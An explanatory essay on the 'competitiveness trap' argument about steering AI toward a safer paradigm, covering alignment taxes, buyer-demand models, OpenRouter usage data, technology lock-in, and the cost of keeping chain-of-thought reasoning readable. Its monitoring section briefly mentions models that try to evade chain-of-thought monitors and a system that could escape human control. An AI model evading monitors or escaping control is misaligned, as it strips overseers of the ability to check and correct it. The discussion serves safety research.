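# The competitiveness trap in promoting a safer AI paradigm

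## The argument and the terms it uses

The competitiveness trap is an argument in AI safety about a plan to get the world to build AI in a different, safer way. Much safety research tries to improve the kinds of system that companies already sell, but some researchers would rather replace them. They think the basic recipe behind today's strongest systems (the training objective, the architecture and the way people use the result) makes them hard to understand and control, and that another recipe would do better. Such a recipe is called a paradigm, and deliberately trying to change which paradigm becomes dominant is called steering.

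A safer AI system needs users, and companies and their customers choose AI systems mostly for their capability and price. If the safer system does much less than its rivals, few people will switch, and the dangerous systems will stay in use. So its promoters have to make it about as capable as its rivals. That means working at the frontier, the level of the most capable existing systems, and frontier work is a large part of what worried the promoters in the first place.

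Laid out as premises, the argument is this:

1. Users and developers choose among AI systems mainly on capability and cost.
2. A safer paradigm must therefore come close to parity with its rival in order to displace it, which means taking over most of the uses the rival now serves.
3. Reaching parity requires capability work at the frontier.
4. That work adds to the danger its promoters wanted to reduce.

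Each premise can fail separately. The word "mainly" in premise 1 leaves open the size of the tolerated margin, which is the largest capability deficit at which a safer system still keeps a stated share of users. If the margin is wide, the safer system doesn't need near-parity and premise 2 is false. Premise 3 is an engineering claim, and it weakens if the safer design can get most of its capability from work that others have already published. Premise 4 depends on capability spillover, in which others adopt the general capability gains from safety-motivated work without the safety property.

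The four premises together do not quite show that steering is a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the safer paradigm displaces its rival, *B* the reduction in risk if it does, and *C* the risk that the capability work adds whether or not the plan succeeds. Ignoring any benefit short of displacement, steering is worth doing when *pB* > *C*. Premises 1 and 2 are reasons to think *p* is small, and premises 3 and 4 are reasons to think *C* is more than zero. Someone could accept all four and still favour steering because they think *B* is enormous.

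### The exchange of April 2025

Much of the current discussion goes back to an online forum thread by Abram Demski, who works on the mathematical theory of agents. He started it after listening to a podcast about near-term AI forecasts. That podcast, *AI 2027* (Patel, 2025), was an interview with Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, released on 3 April 2025. *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* (Vladimir_Nesov, 2025), a separate post that expands one of Nesov's replies to Demski, appeared on 9 April, so the thread opened between those dates.

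Demski's first priority was to develop a safer technology that the leading laboratories could switch to. He argued that a laboratory with no alternative has a strong incentive to explain away signs that its systems are misaligned, and that an available substitute makes it easier to take those signs seriously. He was open to a range of approaches, from small changes in existing models to a new theory built from scratch.

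Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied that he was sceptical of this whole family of strategies. He thought it would be very hard to make the alternative competitive enough, and he had other hopes that seemed helpful and more achievable. He did not expect powerful AI to come from the most straightforward extrapolation of current methods, and thought the paradigm might well change. But he doubted that anyone could push it towards something quite different and safer.

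Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, agreed and turned the doubt into a general pattern. Some technology X harms the public, but X is very competitive, because each actor who uses it gains a lot. He saw three ordinary responses:

- mitigate the harm, if necessary with new technology for the purpose;
- put safeguards in place, whether existing ones or new ones;
- ban or govern X.

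The steering strategy is to skip all of these and develop a fundamentally different technology, Y, that does the same job without the harm but is slightly less competitive. Gietelink Oldenziel thought that people who favour this strategy overrate how much individuals, governments or society as a whole can influence the course of technology. He also suspected that the idea appeals partly because it sounds good, and that it can do net harm by drawing effort away from duller measures that work.

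He distinguished this from similar cases in which the harmless technology wins simply because it is the better product. His example was the billiard ball, which manufacturers once made from ivory and later from plastic. As he recalled, they developed the plastic ball partly to save elephants, but he thought it won because it was far cheaper.

The two cases create a dilemma for anyone who wants to steer AI development toward a safer design. Nobody will adopt the design if it is less competitive, and the market would have adopted it without any steering if it is more competitive. This implies that steering is futile, whereas premises 3 and 4 of the four-premise argument imply that it is harmful. In that exchange, Greenblatt and Gietelink Oldenziel argued that competing would be difficult and would waste effort. Neither rested his case on the claim that catching up would itself speed up dangerous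 AI.

Some replies found gaps in the dilemma. One participant objected that safety and usefulness are not opposed in general, and offered explosives as a loose analogy. Early industrial chemists knew only one or two ways to make an explosive, so armies put up with unstable ones and lost soldiers to accidents. Later chemists knew many ways, some of which produced explosives that were both stable and effective. The participant suggested that AI might develop similarly, because the first method people happen to find is unlikely to be the best, and a field with dozens of methods could find one that produces equally capable AI with goals its builders can specify. The participant conceded the big difference that a bad enough failure with advanced AI may leave no chance to try again.

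The concession bears on the dilemma's second half. Even if the market would eventually have reached a safer and better design, that design might have arrived ten years after the dangerous one, so steering could still matter by bringing the date forward. The first half has a gap too, because "less competitive" covers everything from a trivial deficit to a hopeless one, and buyers may accept a trivial one. Other replies pointed to regulation, since governments routinely make products more expensive or worse for the sake of safety. Gietelink Oldenziel's main test case was solar energy, and the participants could not agree on whether it supported or weakened his argument.

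### Today's paradigm and its proposed replacements

Today's leading method for building AI has two main stages. Developers first pretrain a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. They then train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure rewards the attempts that succeed, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to make similar attempts more likely. The result is an agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps. Safety researchers worry most about the second stage, because rewarding the outcome of a long series of actions can favour methods nobody intended.

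The proposed replacements differ a good deal in how far they depart from this:

- Scientist AI, a proposal from Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own.
- Demski's suggestion of "de-agentified" AI would drop direct reinforcement over long chains of activity and build tools that extend a person's own thinking, something like a very powerful autocomplete.
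- He also speculated about networks close to current ones that plan with an explicit model of the world, which might make their reasoning easier to inspect.
- Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision under deep uncertainty that Vanessa Kosoy helped to develop, might one day supply the basis for agents with provable properties.
- Imitative amplification, which Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, analyses in detail, repeatedly trains a model to imitate a human who answers questions with the model's help.

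People disagree about which of these would be a new paradigm. Greenblatt puts language models and MuZero, a 2019 game-playing system trained by reinforcement learning, in the same machine-learning paradigm and expects many safety techniques to transfer between them, though the writer he was answering considers the two wildly different for alignment. Hubinger similarly treats amplification as a proposal within current machine learning. Under the definition used here, a change in the training objective or in how a model is used is enough to make a new paradigm.

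A design close to today's recipe can reuse existing models and tools, so it takes much less work to bring to parity than one built on different foundations. But its improvements are also easier for rivals to copy.

### What "competitive" means

An invented example will help explain the remaining terms. Suppose one firm sells Courier, a conventional agent that completes 90 of 100 typical office jobs at $1.00 each. Another firm builds Almanac, which answers questions and drafts plans, showing its evidence so that people can check it, but never acts on its own. When a person carries out its plans, Almanac completes 81 of the 100 jobs at $1.30 each. It reaches the market nine months after Courier.

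Those differences, nine jobs in a hundred, thirty cents a job and nine months, are Almanac's alignment tax. The forum LessWrong defines the term as the extra cost of an aligned system compared with an unaligned alternative. The word "tax" is slightly misleading, because the cost may be developer time, computing power or lost performance as well as money. With no tax, there would be no reason to deploy the unaligned system. At the other extreme, alignment would destroy all of the performance, leaving a choice between an unaligned system and no benefit from AI. Real cases presumably lie between these extremes.

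How much tax people will accept is a separate question, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike has given rough figures for it. Suppose half of Courier's customers would use Almanac if it fell short of Courier by no more than five jobs in a hundred. The tolerated margin at a 50% share is then five points, and Almanac's shortfall exceeds it by four points.

According to LessWrong, Paul Christiano distinguishes two broad ways of dealing with the tax. One is to have the will to pay it, so that companies or governments accept the extra cost and hold back a system until it is aligned. The other is to reduce it, either by advancing algorithms that are already easier to align or by making existing algorithms more alignable. Improving Almanac and making Courier safer are both efforts to reduce the tax, but only the work on Almanac is steering.

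A single figure for the tax can hide which part of it makes a system uncompetitive. Kokotajlo (2020), in *Three kinds of competitiveness*, separates three parts. A system is performance-competitive to the extent that it does the relevant tasks as well as its rivals, cost-competitive to the extent that it costs less to build or run, and date-competitive to the extent that its makers can create it sooner than its rivals, or not much later. Almanac is somewhat behind on all three, and which shortfall matters depends on the contest. Kokotajlo illustrates this with scenarios that he does not present as forecasts.

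In one scenario, AI at some level of performance starts improving so fast inside a single laboratory that whoever gets there first gains decisive power. A rival project with a system twice as capable at half the price loses if it needs 100 days longer, so no improvement in quality would make up for Almanac's nine months. In another, the world economy fills with AI agents gradually over several decades. The late launch hardly matters there, but the nine jobs and thirty cents matter a great deal. In a third, powerful factions spend almost a decade outmanoeuvring one another, and the side with the best AI advisers wins. If Almanac gave better strategic advice than Courier, it could win despite its price and its failure to do office work.

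So "parity" in premise 2 has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the contest. In the April 2025 thread, one participant thought it at least 80% likely that language models with added tools would lead to human-level general AI within about five years, which would leave almost no time for a design that starts from scratch. Kosoy thought it more likely than not that more than fifteen years remained. They could agree on all of a new design's technical merits and still disagree about whether it was date-competitive.

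Kokotajlo also worries that in any contest between aligned and unaligned AI, not just one involving a new paradigm, some unaligned system will gain an advantage by cutting corners that aligned systems won't. He thinks the advantage may be small, in which case it would matter only under extreme competition on cost and performance. Long contests are more dangerous in this respect because small advantages have time to add up, but very short ones leave no time for alignment. He suggests hoping for a contest of intermediate length.

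Hubinger divides competitiveness differently, into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A method is training-competitive if a team with a reasonable lead could use it without losing that lead. Suppose switching to Almanac's method would set Courier's maker back nine months. The method is training-competitive if the firm has a year's lead, since three months would remain, but not if it has a six-month lead, since it would fall behind. A finished system is performance-competitive if it would fill the economic roles that people want advanced AI to fill. If customers mostly want software that works unattended overnight, Almanac is not performance-competitive, however good its plans are.

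This is a looser standard than Kokotajlo's, since a system can fill a role adequately without matching the best rival in that role. Hubinger's reason for requiring competitiveness also goes beyond sales. He points out that doing nothing is perfectly safe but leaves the world no better off than it would have been by default. A safe system has to reduce overall risk, and he lists several ways it might: by providing a model of how to build safe advanced AI, by being powerful enough to help with alignment research, or by giving its owners a decisive strategic advantage that they use to lower the risk. Almanac could do the first two with a small share of Courier's market.

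## How much lost capability buyers will accept

Premises 1 and 2 depend on the size of the tolerated margin. Jan Leike, who was working on alignment at OpenAI, offered a rough judgement of it in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. He splits the alignment tax into three parts:

- a performance tax, the capability that a model loses through alignment, compared with an unaligned baseline;
- a development tax, the researchers' time, computing power and payments for human feedback that go into aligning it;
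- a time-to-deployment tax, the calendar time between having a pretrained model and having one aligned well enough to release.

He guessed that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that follows instructions, cost 5–20% as much to develop as GPT-3, the model it was built on. The alignment work on GPT-3 took about nine months. By the time he wrote, his team could repeat it in three because it could reuse data and code. He didn't expect that saving to last, since more capable models would need new techniques.

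A lost benchmark point has no obvious price, so Leike converts the performance tax into computing power. The aligned model uses more computation on each answer, for instance by writing several and keeping the best, until it matches the unaligned model's score. If that takes T% more computation, the tax is T%. For example, the tax is 100% if the aligned model always has to write two answers to match the unaligned model's one.

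In Leike's other example, a model needs four answers on 10% of tasks and one on the rest. He puts the tax at 40%, but the total is 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3 times the original computation, so the tax is 30%.

The conversion is useful because buyers already compare prices, but it fails when no amount of computation can close the gap. Almanac, the invented system that plans but never acts, might draft better plans if it ran longer, but it still couldn't finish a job overnight with nobody there.

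Leike thought that even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, because a company that is 10% more expensive than its competitors could lose many customers in the long run. He thought models sold through an API (an interface that lets a customer's software call the model directly) were especially exposed, since customers can switch easily. His example was DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with stricter safety measures than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and was less widely adopted. He conceded that this was only a correlation, as the products differed in other ways.

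Some alignment work makes a product easier to sell. Human judges preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion, because GPT-3 was trained only to predict text, not to help users. The 10% figure therefore applies only to alignment work that makes a product worse.

### A simple model of the choice

Suppose that buyers give each system the value

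*V* = *aC* − *bP* + *gS*

where *C* is its capability, *P* its price and *S* its safety, and *a*, *b* and *g* are the weights that buyers put on each. Buyers also have private reasons that an outsider can't see, such as habit or a colleague's advice. The logit model, which *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) lists among the workhorse models of consumer choice, treats those reasons as random. A system's share of buyers is then e^*V* divided by the sum of e^*V* over all the systems on offer.

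With two systems, only the difference in value matters. Call the safer system's value minus its rival's Δ. The safer system's share is 1 / (1 + e^−Δ), which is 50% when Δ is zero. If *D* is its capability deficit, then

Δ = −*aD* + *b* × (price advantage) + *g* × (safety advantage)

Setting Δ to zero and solving for *D* gives the tolerated margin for equal shares:

*D* = (*g* × safety advantage + *b* × price advantage) / *a*

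Subtracting ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) inside the brackets gives the margin for any other share *s*. A promoter content with 25% of buyers gains 1.1 / *a* points of margin.

In an invented case where *a* is 0.2 per index point and the two systems differ only in capability, a deficit of 5 points makes Δ equal to −1, and 27% of buyers choose the safer system. With a deficit of 10 points, 12% do. The tolerated margin for equal shares is zero, because the safer system has no other advantage to offset the missing capability. If buyers valued its safety enough to add 1 to Δ, the margin would be 5 points.

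This version assumes that all buyers care equally about capability. Suppose instead that for half of them *a* is 0.05 and for the other half it is 0.35, so that the average is still 0.2:

| Capability deficit | Share if all buyers are alike | Share if buyers differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 50% | 50% |
| 5 points | 27% | 29% |
| 10 points | 12% | 20% |
| 20 points | 2% | 13% |

When buyers differ in how much they value capability, the safer system keeps a niche even with a large capability deficit, but it doesn't displace its rival. At a deficit of 20 points, nearly all of its remaining users come from the half of buyers who care little about capability. The demanding users, who presumably give their systems the hardest and riskiest work, stay with the rival.

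The model also assumes that a point of capability is always worth the same. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (2026) leaves this open, in a formula for the price at which a seller can sell a quantity *t* of text from a model of quality *q*:

*p* = *ωf*(*q*) − *δt*

The price rises with quality because a better model can do a wider range of tasks, and it falls as the quantity grows. At a given price, a model of quality *q*₁ sells *ω*(*f*(*q*₁) − *f*(*q*₂)) / *δ* more than one of quality *q*₂. If *f* is a straight line, a fixed quality gap reduces sales by the same amount however good both systems become. If *f* flattens out, the same gap loses fewer sales as both systems improve, and a safer design could become acceptable without catching up.

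Fitting such a model to market shares isn't enough to determine its weights. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* reports that, in simulated markets, richer choice models matched the shares more closely but estimated buyers' response to price no more accurately.

### What buyers choose

The best public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace that lets software developers use hundreds of models through one interface. Its customers can switch models easily, so capability and price ought to matter more there than almost anywhere else.

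Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage of 249 models on OpenRouter from January to April 2025 and examined what happened when new ones appeared. Developers took up good new models within weeks, as Leike's view of switching costs would suggest, but they didn't all move to the best one. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text) and scored 60.4% on a coding benchmark. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%, but developers used it less. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, closer integration with coding tools, or qualities the benchmark didn't measure. The comparison somewhat understates Gemini's appeal, because for part of the period Google offered only a free version with strict usage limits.

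Claude 3.7 took usage mainly from its predecessor, Claude 3.5, and no obvious amount from DeepSeek, GPT-4o or Llama. If buyers chose models only on capability per dollar, a better model would draw users from every rival.

A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), replaced this preliminary one. It combined OpenRouter data with firms' usage records from Microsoft's Azure cloud and measured capability with an index of eight benchmarks. In December 2025 the best available model scored above 70, but models at about 60 or below accounted for 90% of the tokens from scored models. The median was 44.

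Demand for capability varied widely by task. The models people used for programming scored 51 on average, against 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. The paper concludes that for many uses the extra capability of a frontier model doesn't justify its price.

This is strong evidence against a crude version of premise 2, in which only the best system sells. It is weaker evidence that buyers would accept a safer system's lower capability, because these buyers got lower prices in return. Across models, each additional index point went with a price about 3.9% higher, so a model ten points lower cost about a third less. Almanac's users have to accept less capability and pay 30% more. A small model from a leading laboratory is also not a rival paradigm, since Google's cheap Flash models, for example, are built the same way as its expensive ones.

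The same paper allows a partial check of Leike's 10%. Many companies host the same open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Demirer and colleagues compared day-to-day price changes among hosts of the same model and estimated a price elasticity of −1.11. A host that charged 10% more would lose about 10% of its usage, a real but hardly prohibitive loss. That is surprisingly little, given that the products are nearly identical and buyers have little reason to stay with the more expensive host. The estimate may even overstate how closely buyers watch prices, since OpenRouter's software often picks the host and takes price into account.

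Leike was talking about the long run, though, and day-to-day responses can't show how many customers would leave over a year or two. His performance tax becomes a price increase only if extra computation can restore the lost capability.

### Open-weight models as a natural comparison

Open-weight models come closer to a test of premise 2, because for several years they have been somewhat less capable than the best closed models and much cheaper. In May 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months. Frontier models' scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, have recently risen by about 15 points a year, so a four-month lag is a gap of about 5 points.

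Demirer and colleagues found that open models were 87% cheaper than closed models with the same measured capability. In the introduction they describe open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens as consistently below 30%, but their detailed results show it rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. Part of the fall came from xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, a fast, cheap closed model.

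*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) tries to explain why open models weren't used more. Between May and September 2025, they supplied about 20% of OpenRouter's tokens and earned about 4% of its revenue, even though they reached roughly 90% of closed models' performance on a graduate-level science test at about a sixth of the price. Some beat popular closed models. Qwen 235B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 75% on that test, compared with 67% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and also did better on a coding test. GPT-4.1 still had orders of magnitude more usage, although it cost $2.00 per million tokens and Qwen cost $0.18.

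Nagle and Yue then compared the usage of open and closed models, controlling for price and benchmark scores. Open models had 63% to 88% less usage, depending on the version of the analysis. The result was not statistically significant in the versions that let the effect of openness vary with benchmark scores, and they stress that it is an association and doesn't establish a cause.

In the logit model, a gap like this acts as a fixed handicap that subtracts 1.0 to 2.1 from Δ. An open model with the same capability and price as its rival would get between 11% and 27% of buyers. With *a* at 0.2, the handicap equals a deficit of 5 to 10 points of capability. If a safer system from an unfamiliar maker had a similar handicap, it would win less than half the market even at parity. Premise 2 may therefore understate the difficulty, because a promoter could do all the frontier work that premise 3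 requires and still fail to displace the rival.

The possible causes of this handicap matter because a safer design would share only some of them. Nagle and Yue list the cost of rebuilding workflows, the lack of an established company to hold liable, worries about foreign models and ignorance of the alternatives. They also note that benchmarks may miss qualities such as safety, alignment and a low rate of invented facts. If closed models are better in those respects, part of the handicap comes from buyers paying for safety, which would help a safer design.

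Differences between hosts also make buyers' choices harder to interpret, because a developer who avoids a cheap open model may be avoiding an unreliable host. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) points out that a buyer who picks a host for an open model risks timeouts, badly formatted output, cut-off context and gradual changes in quality. Public data cover hosts' cost and speed better than they cover whether their answers are equally good.

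The pattern changed after March 2026. Asplund (2026), in *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year*, reports that Chinese open models then rose to more than half of OpenRouter's usage, nearly tripling total token volume, while OpenRouter's revenue per token fell by about 60%. Only months earlier, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, had described an "equilibrium" with open models at roughly 30%. Their report came from OpenRouter and one of its investors, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, so neither was a neutral observer. The open share had also changed too much during 2025 to call it an equilibrium with confidence.

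A shorter lag doesn't seem to explain the jump. Nagle and Yue found that open models caught up on the science test within about 13 weeks in early 2025, and Epoch's later figure of four months is, if anything, longer. The two measures differ, so the comparison is loose. Still, buyers seem to have accepted a similar gap far more readily in 2026 than in 2025, which suggests that the gap they will tolerate can change. It depends on prices, the mix of tasks and familiarity with the alternatives.

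This is mildly encouraging for a safer design. But the open models are heavily discounted, and buyers who adopt one don't have to change how they work, because open and closed models are built in the same basic way. Token counts also exaggerate how much work has moved to open models. An agent that runs for an hour uses far more tokens than a person asking a question, and a developer may give the long, easy parts of a job to an open model while keeping the difficult parts on a closed one.

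### Whether buyers pay for safety

None of the OpenRouter studies includes a safety score as a possible explanation of demand, so the weight *g* is unknown. An experiment could estimate it by offering buyers pairs of systems that differ in capability, price and safety record. The purchases would have to be real, because survey respondents can say they value safety without paying for it. The ratio *g* / *a* would then express the value of safety in capability points.

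Some buyers seem to pay for their own protection, but high stakes don't reliably lead people to buy expensive models. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people who used models for finance and health paid above the median price, and attributed this to a need for accuracy and reliability. Demirer and colleagues, using a different set of prices, found that legal users paid only $0.16 per million input tokens, about the least of any group.

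Even a large *g* might not help against the dangers that worry promoters of a safer paradigm. Suppose Courier, the conventional agent in the invented example, destroys a customer's files once in every 1,000 jobs, costing the customer $500 each time, or an average of 50 cents a job. Almanac can't make that mistake, so a self-interested buyer has a reason to value its safety at 50 cents a job, which is more than the extra 30 cents it charges.

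Now suppose the main danger is a catastrophe that would harm everyone, and that it would become less likely if the whole market moved to Almanac. One customer among a million reduces the danger by about a millionth by switching, but bears the whole loss of nine jobs in a hundred. Almost all of the benefit goes to other people, so buyers could be terrified of advanced AI and still choose Courier.

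How much lost capability buyers will accept depends on how closely a design's safety in everyday use is linked to its safety against catastrophe. If a system is less likely both to delete files and to escape human control, developers can sell it on its everyday safety. Today's customers have almost no reason to pay for a design whose only advantage is a better theoretical guarantee about far more powerful successors.

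### Revenue and capability over time

A company that trails the frontier loses income as well as users. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, observed that revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, a company four months behind trails by 5 points. If revenue depended on capability in exactly this way, that lag would reduce the company's revenue by about 54% (10^(−5/15) ≈ 0.46).

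The same observation isn't a reliable source for the weight *a*, because it follows one industry over time, whereas a demand curve describes what different products would sell on the same day. Dividing the natural logarithm of 10 by 15 gives 0.15 per point, not far from the invented 0.2. But from one year to the next, companies also built new products, signed up customers, added data centres and taught people what models are good for. Some of the tenfold growth would have happened even if capability had stood still, which would make 54% too high.

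It could also be too low. A company that now sells what the leader sold four months ago is in a worse position than the leader was then, because the leader had no better product to compete against. Open models were in a similar position in the first half of 2025, when they trailed the frontier by about three months and earned about 4% of OpenRouter's revenue. Most of that shortfall reflects low prices and low usage for reasons other than capability, so the 4%, like the 54%, is not a measure of demand.

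### How a gap can grow

Revenue pays for the computing power that produces capability, so a developer that loses revenue because its system is less capable can fall further behind. Suppose the safer system is *D* points behind, revenue follows the logit rule with everything else equal, and both developers spend the same fraction of revenue on computation. The rival then has e^(*aD*) times as much computation for the next generation of models. If a developer gains *c* points each time its computation grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), the difference in spending adds *acD* points to the gap.

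Imitation works in the other direction. The developer that is behind can read the leader's papers, hire its staff or train on its model's output. If this leaves a fraction *r* of the old gap, the next gap is

*D*′ = (*r* + *ac*) × *D*

With *a* at 0.2 and *c* at 2 points, *ac* is 0.4. If imitation removes half of the gap in each generation, the multiplier is 0.9, and a 5-point deficit shrinks to about 3 points after five generations. If imitation removes only 30%, the multiplier is 1.1 and the deficit grows to about 8 points, so a small difference in how easily a developer can copy the leader decides whether the developer catches up.

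Open-weight developers seem to have been on the favourable side of that line. Nagle and Yue found that the average time open models took to match closed ones on the science test fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 a year later, despite open models' tiny share of OpenRouter's revenue. Many of their developers belong to large companies that earn their income elsewhere. They were also building the same kind of system as the leaders, so the leaders' methods worked for them too. Developers of a safer paradigm could do without revenue for a while if they had a rich sponsor, but the further their design departed from today's, the less they could copy.

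Google DeepMind's April 2025 paper on its approach to the safety of artificial general intelligence assumes that the current paradigm will continue for now, partly because researchers' skills and the industry's infrastructure are specialised for it. Engineers know how to keep very large training runs stable, and companies have designed chips, software and data centres around them. A new paradigm that couldn't use this expertise and infrastructure would start at a disadvantage even if its basic idea were better.

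That argument rests on present investment, and Google DeepMind has an obvious stake in the paradigm it describes. The argument is also weaker against safer designs that stay close to current methods, since those designs can reuse the same chips and tools.

In 1989, the economist W. Brian Arthur modeled how a technology's early lead can become permanent. In his model, people choose between technologies A and B one after another, in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, because its makers learn from experience and other people build tools for it.

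Suppose someone values technology B 4 units more than technology A, and each earlier adopter adds 0.1 units to a technology's value. Once A is more than 40 adopters ahead, even this person chooses A. If those who prefer A have equally strong tastes, everyone now chooses A and its lead can only grow. Because who arrives early is random, the winner can depend on chance. The losing technology might have been better for everybody with the same amount of use.

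In the model, delay also makes steering more expensive. When A leads by 50, a payment of 1 unit is enough to bring a natural B user back to B. At a lead of 100 it takes 6 units, and at 200 it takes 16. This reason for caring about dates differs from Kokotajlo's. A late design has already lost months of sales, and each new customer also becomes harder to win.

The AI market has some features of Arthur's model. Aubakirova and colleagues describe groups of early users who settled on the first model to handle a particular kind of work. About 40% of the people who began using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June were still using it five months later, well above the rate for people who started later. With OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini, only those who started at its launch stayed in large numbers. Aubakirova and colleagues think developers build their systems around the first model that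 works and then have little reason to rebuild them. On Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that half of firms used more than one model by mid-2025, but most of those firms still concentrated over 90% of their usage in one.

In other ways the market looks competitive. None of the ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led at some point in the year. Du (2026) calculated in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 in three years, roughly the change from two equal competitors to five.

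This turnover is encouraging for a new company, but it is little evidence that a new paradigm could succeed. The models that replaced one another were all built with today's leading recipe or something very close to it, and customers could swap them by changing a line of code. Every new entrant added to the tools, skills and customer habits that favour that recipe, so the technology can become more entrenched even while the companies sharing it compete fiercely.

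Most of the world's nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water. In a 1990 study, Robin Cowan argued that this design won even though it was considered inferior to some alternatives, including gas-cooled reactors. The United States Navy had chosen light water for its submarines and spent heavily on developing it, so the design had a large head start when a civilian market appeared and was entrenched by the time the others were ready to compete.

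The Navy chose a reactor to power a submarine, and power companies later adopted the design. A sponsor with different priorities might have given another design the same head start, which is roughly what promoters of a safer AI paradigm hope to do. But the Navy acted before there was a civilian market to win over, while these promoters would start with hundreds of billions of dollars already committed to the current paradigm.

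## What safer designs cost in capability today

The cleanest way to measure the disadvantage of a safety feature is to train two models that differ only in that feature and compare them. Developers rarely do this at full scale because the second training run costs about as much as the first. Most published figures come from comparing a safer design with whatever rival was available, and they use different units, including test scores, computing power, waiting time and years of labour.

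### Reasoning in readable text

Most of today's strongest models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another model can read these steps and may catch a harmful plan before the model carries it out. This case is unusual for the competitiveness argument because the safer feature is already standard, so its supporters only have to stop rival designs that lack it from taking over.

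Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* that new training practices or architectures could make chains of thought harder to monitor. They measure whether a human can follow a chain of thought, and whether it contains all the reasoning a human would need to produce the same output. The frontier models they tested did well on both measures. These results are evidence about models in ordinary use, and the paper recommends separate stress tests for models that try to evade their monitors.

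Longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, so a developer can replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks long enough to match its capability. In December 2025, OpenAI researchers described this exchange and called the extra computation it requires for each answer the "monitorability tax".

The idea is close to Leike's way of converting lost performance into computing power. In a hypothetical example, a large model uses 10 units of computation per token and writes 500 tokens, or 5,000 units in total. A smaller model uses 2 units per token but needs 3,500 tokens to do equally well, or 7,000 units, so the tax is 40%. A smaller model can make up the difference this way only below the frontier. If the largest model is already thinking for as long as is useful, a smaller one can't match it by thinking longer.

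The alternative to reasoning in readable text is latent reasoning, in which the model works in vectors, the lists of numbers it passes between its layers. A model has to generate text one token at a time, but it can hold several reasoning steps in vectors at once and revise them all together.

*Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) introduces a latent model called LOTUS. It places 150 blank positions between a question and its answer, 25 for each of up to six reasoning steps, and runs them repeatedly through the same network. During training, each position learns to predict the matching token of a written solution. In use, the model produces the answer directly from the vectors at these positions, without writing out the steps.

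These are the percentages of school mathematics problems that each method solved on a test called GSM8K:

| Model size | Readable reasoning | Earlier latent method | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million parameters | 42.7 | 42.6 | 44.1 |
| 1 billion | 58.4 | 56.1 | 57.3 |
| 3 billion | 71.5 | 62.3 | 70.0 |

The earlier method matched readable reasoning in the smallest model but fell 9 points behind it in the largest. LOTUS stayed much closer. Fan and colleagues conclude that its gap doesn't widen with scale, but the point estimates go from a lead of 1.4 points to a deficit of 1.5, and the largest model has only three billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. On three other sets of problems, the largest LOTUS model did slightly better than readable reasoning, averaging 63.9% against 62.1%.

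LOTUS saves time. The largest model's reasoning phase took 133 milliseconds instead of 339, and 141 instead of 964 when the written solutions used full sentences rather than bare formulas. But Fan and colleagues timed one question at a time. The formula solutions should seldom need more than 150 tokens, while LOTUS runs all 150 positions through the network at least six times, so it does at least six times as much arithmetic. A chip serving one user has spare capacity for the extra arithmetic, but a busy data centre has much less, so LOTUS could easily be more expensive to run there.

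*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops* (Grau García, Padrés Masdemont et al., 2026) reports a similar result on programming. A latent model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 63.6% on four tests, against 63.2% for readable reasoning. Its reasoning phase was about 42 times faster, but its overall throughput was only 9.2% higher, presumably because writing the answer took most of the time.

Reasoning of any kind can improve scores on these tests only a little, since a model trained on answers alone scored 62.7%. Extra latent computation didn't help either. A simpler version of the model scored 61.7% with eight passes through the network and 63.1% with two.

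So a developer who keeps readable reasoning currently gives up some speed but hardly any accuracy. Neither study tests the long problems that frontier models work on, where a chain of thought can run to many thousands of tokens and a large speed advantage would matter much more.

Switching might also reduce safety less than one would expect. When Fan and colleagues read LOTUS's vectors through its ordinary output layer, the top prediction matched the token in the written solution 71% of the time. However, LOTUS was trained on written solutions. Training a model only on whether its answers were right would not encourage readable vectors in the same way.

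### Models built to be interpretable

A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly its parts influence one another. In an ordinary, dense network, almost all weights are nonzero, and any one part may contribute to many unrelated computations. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models whose weights are mostly zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero.

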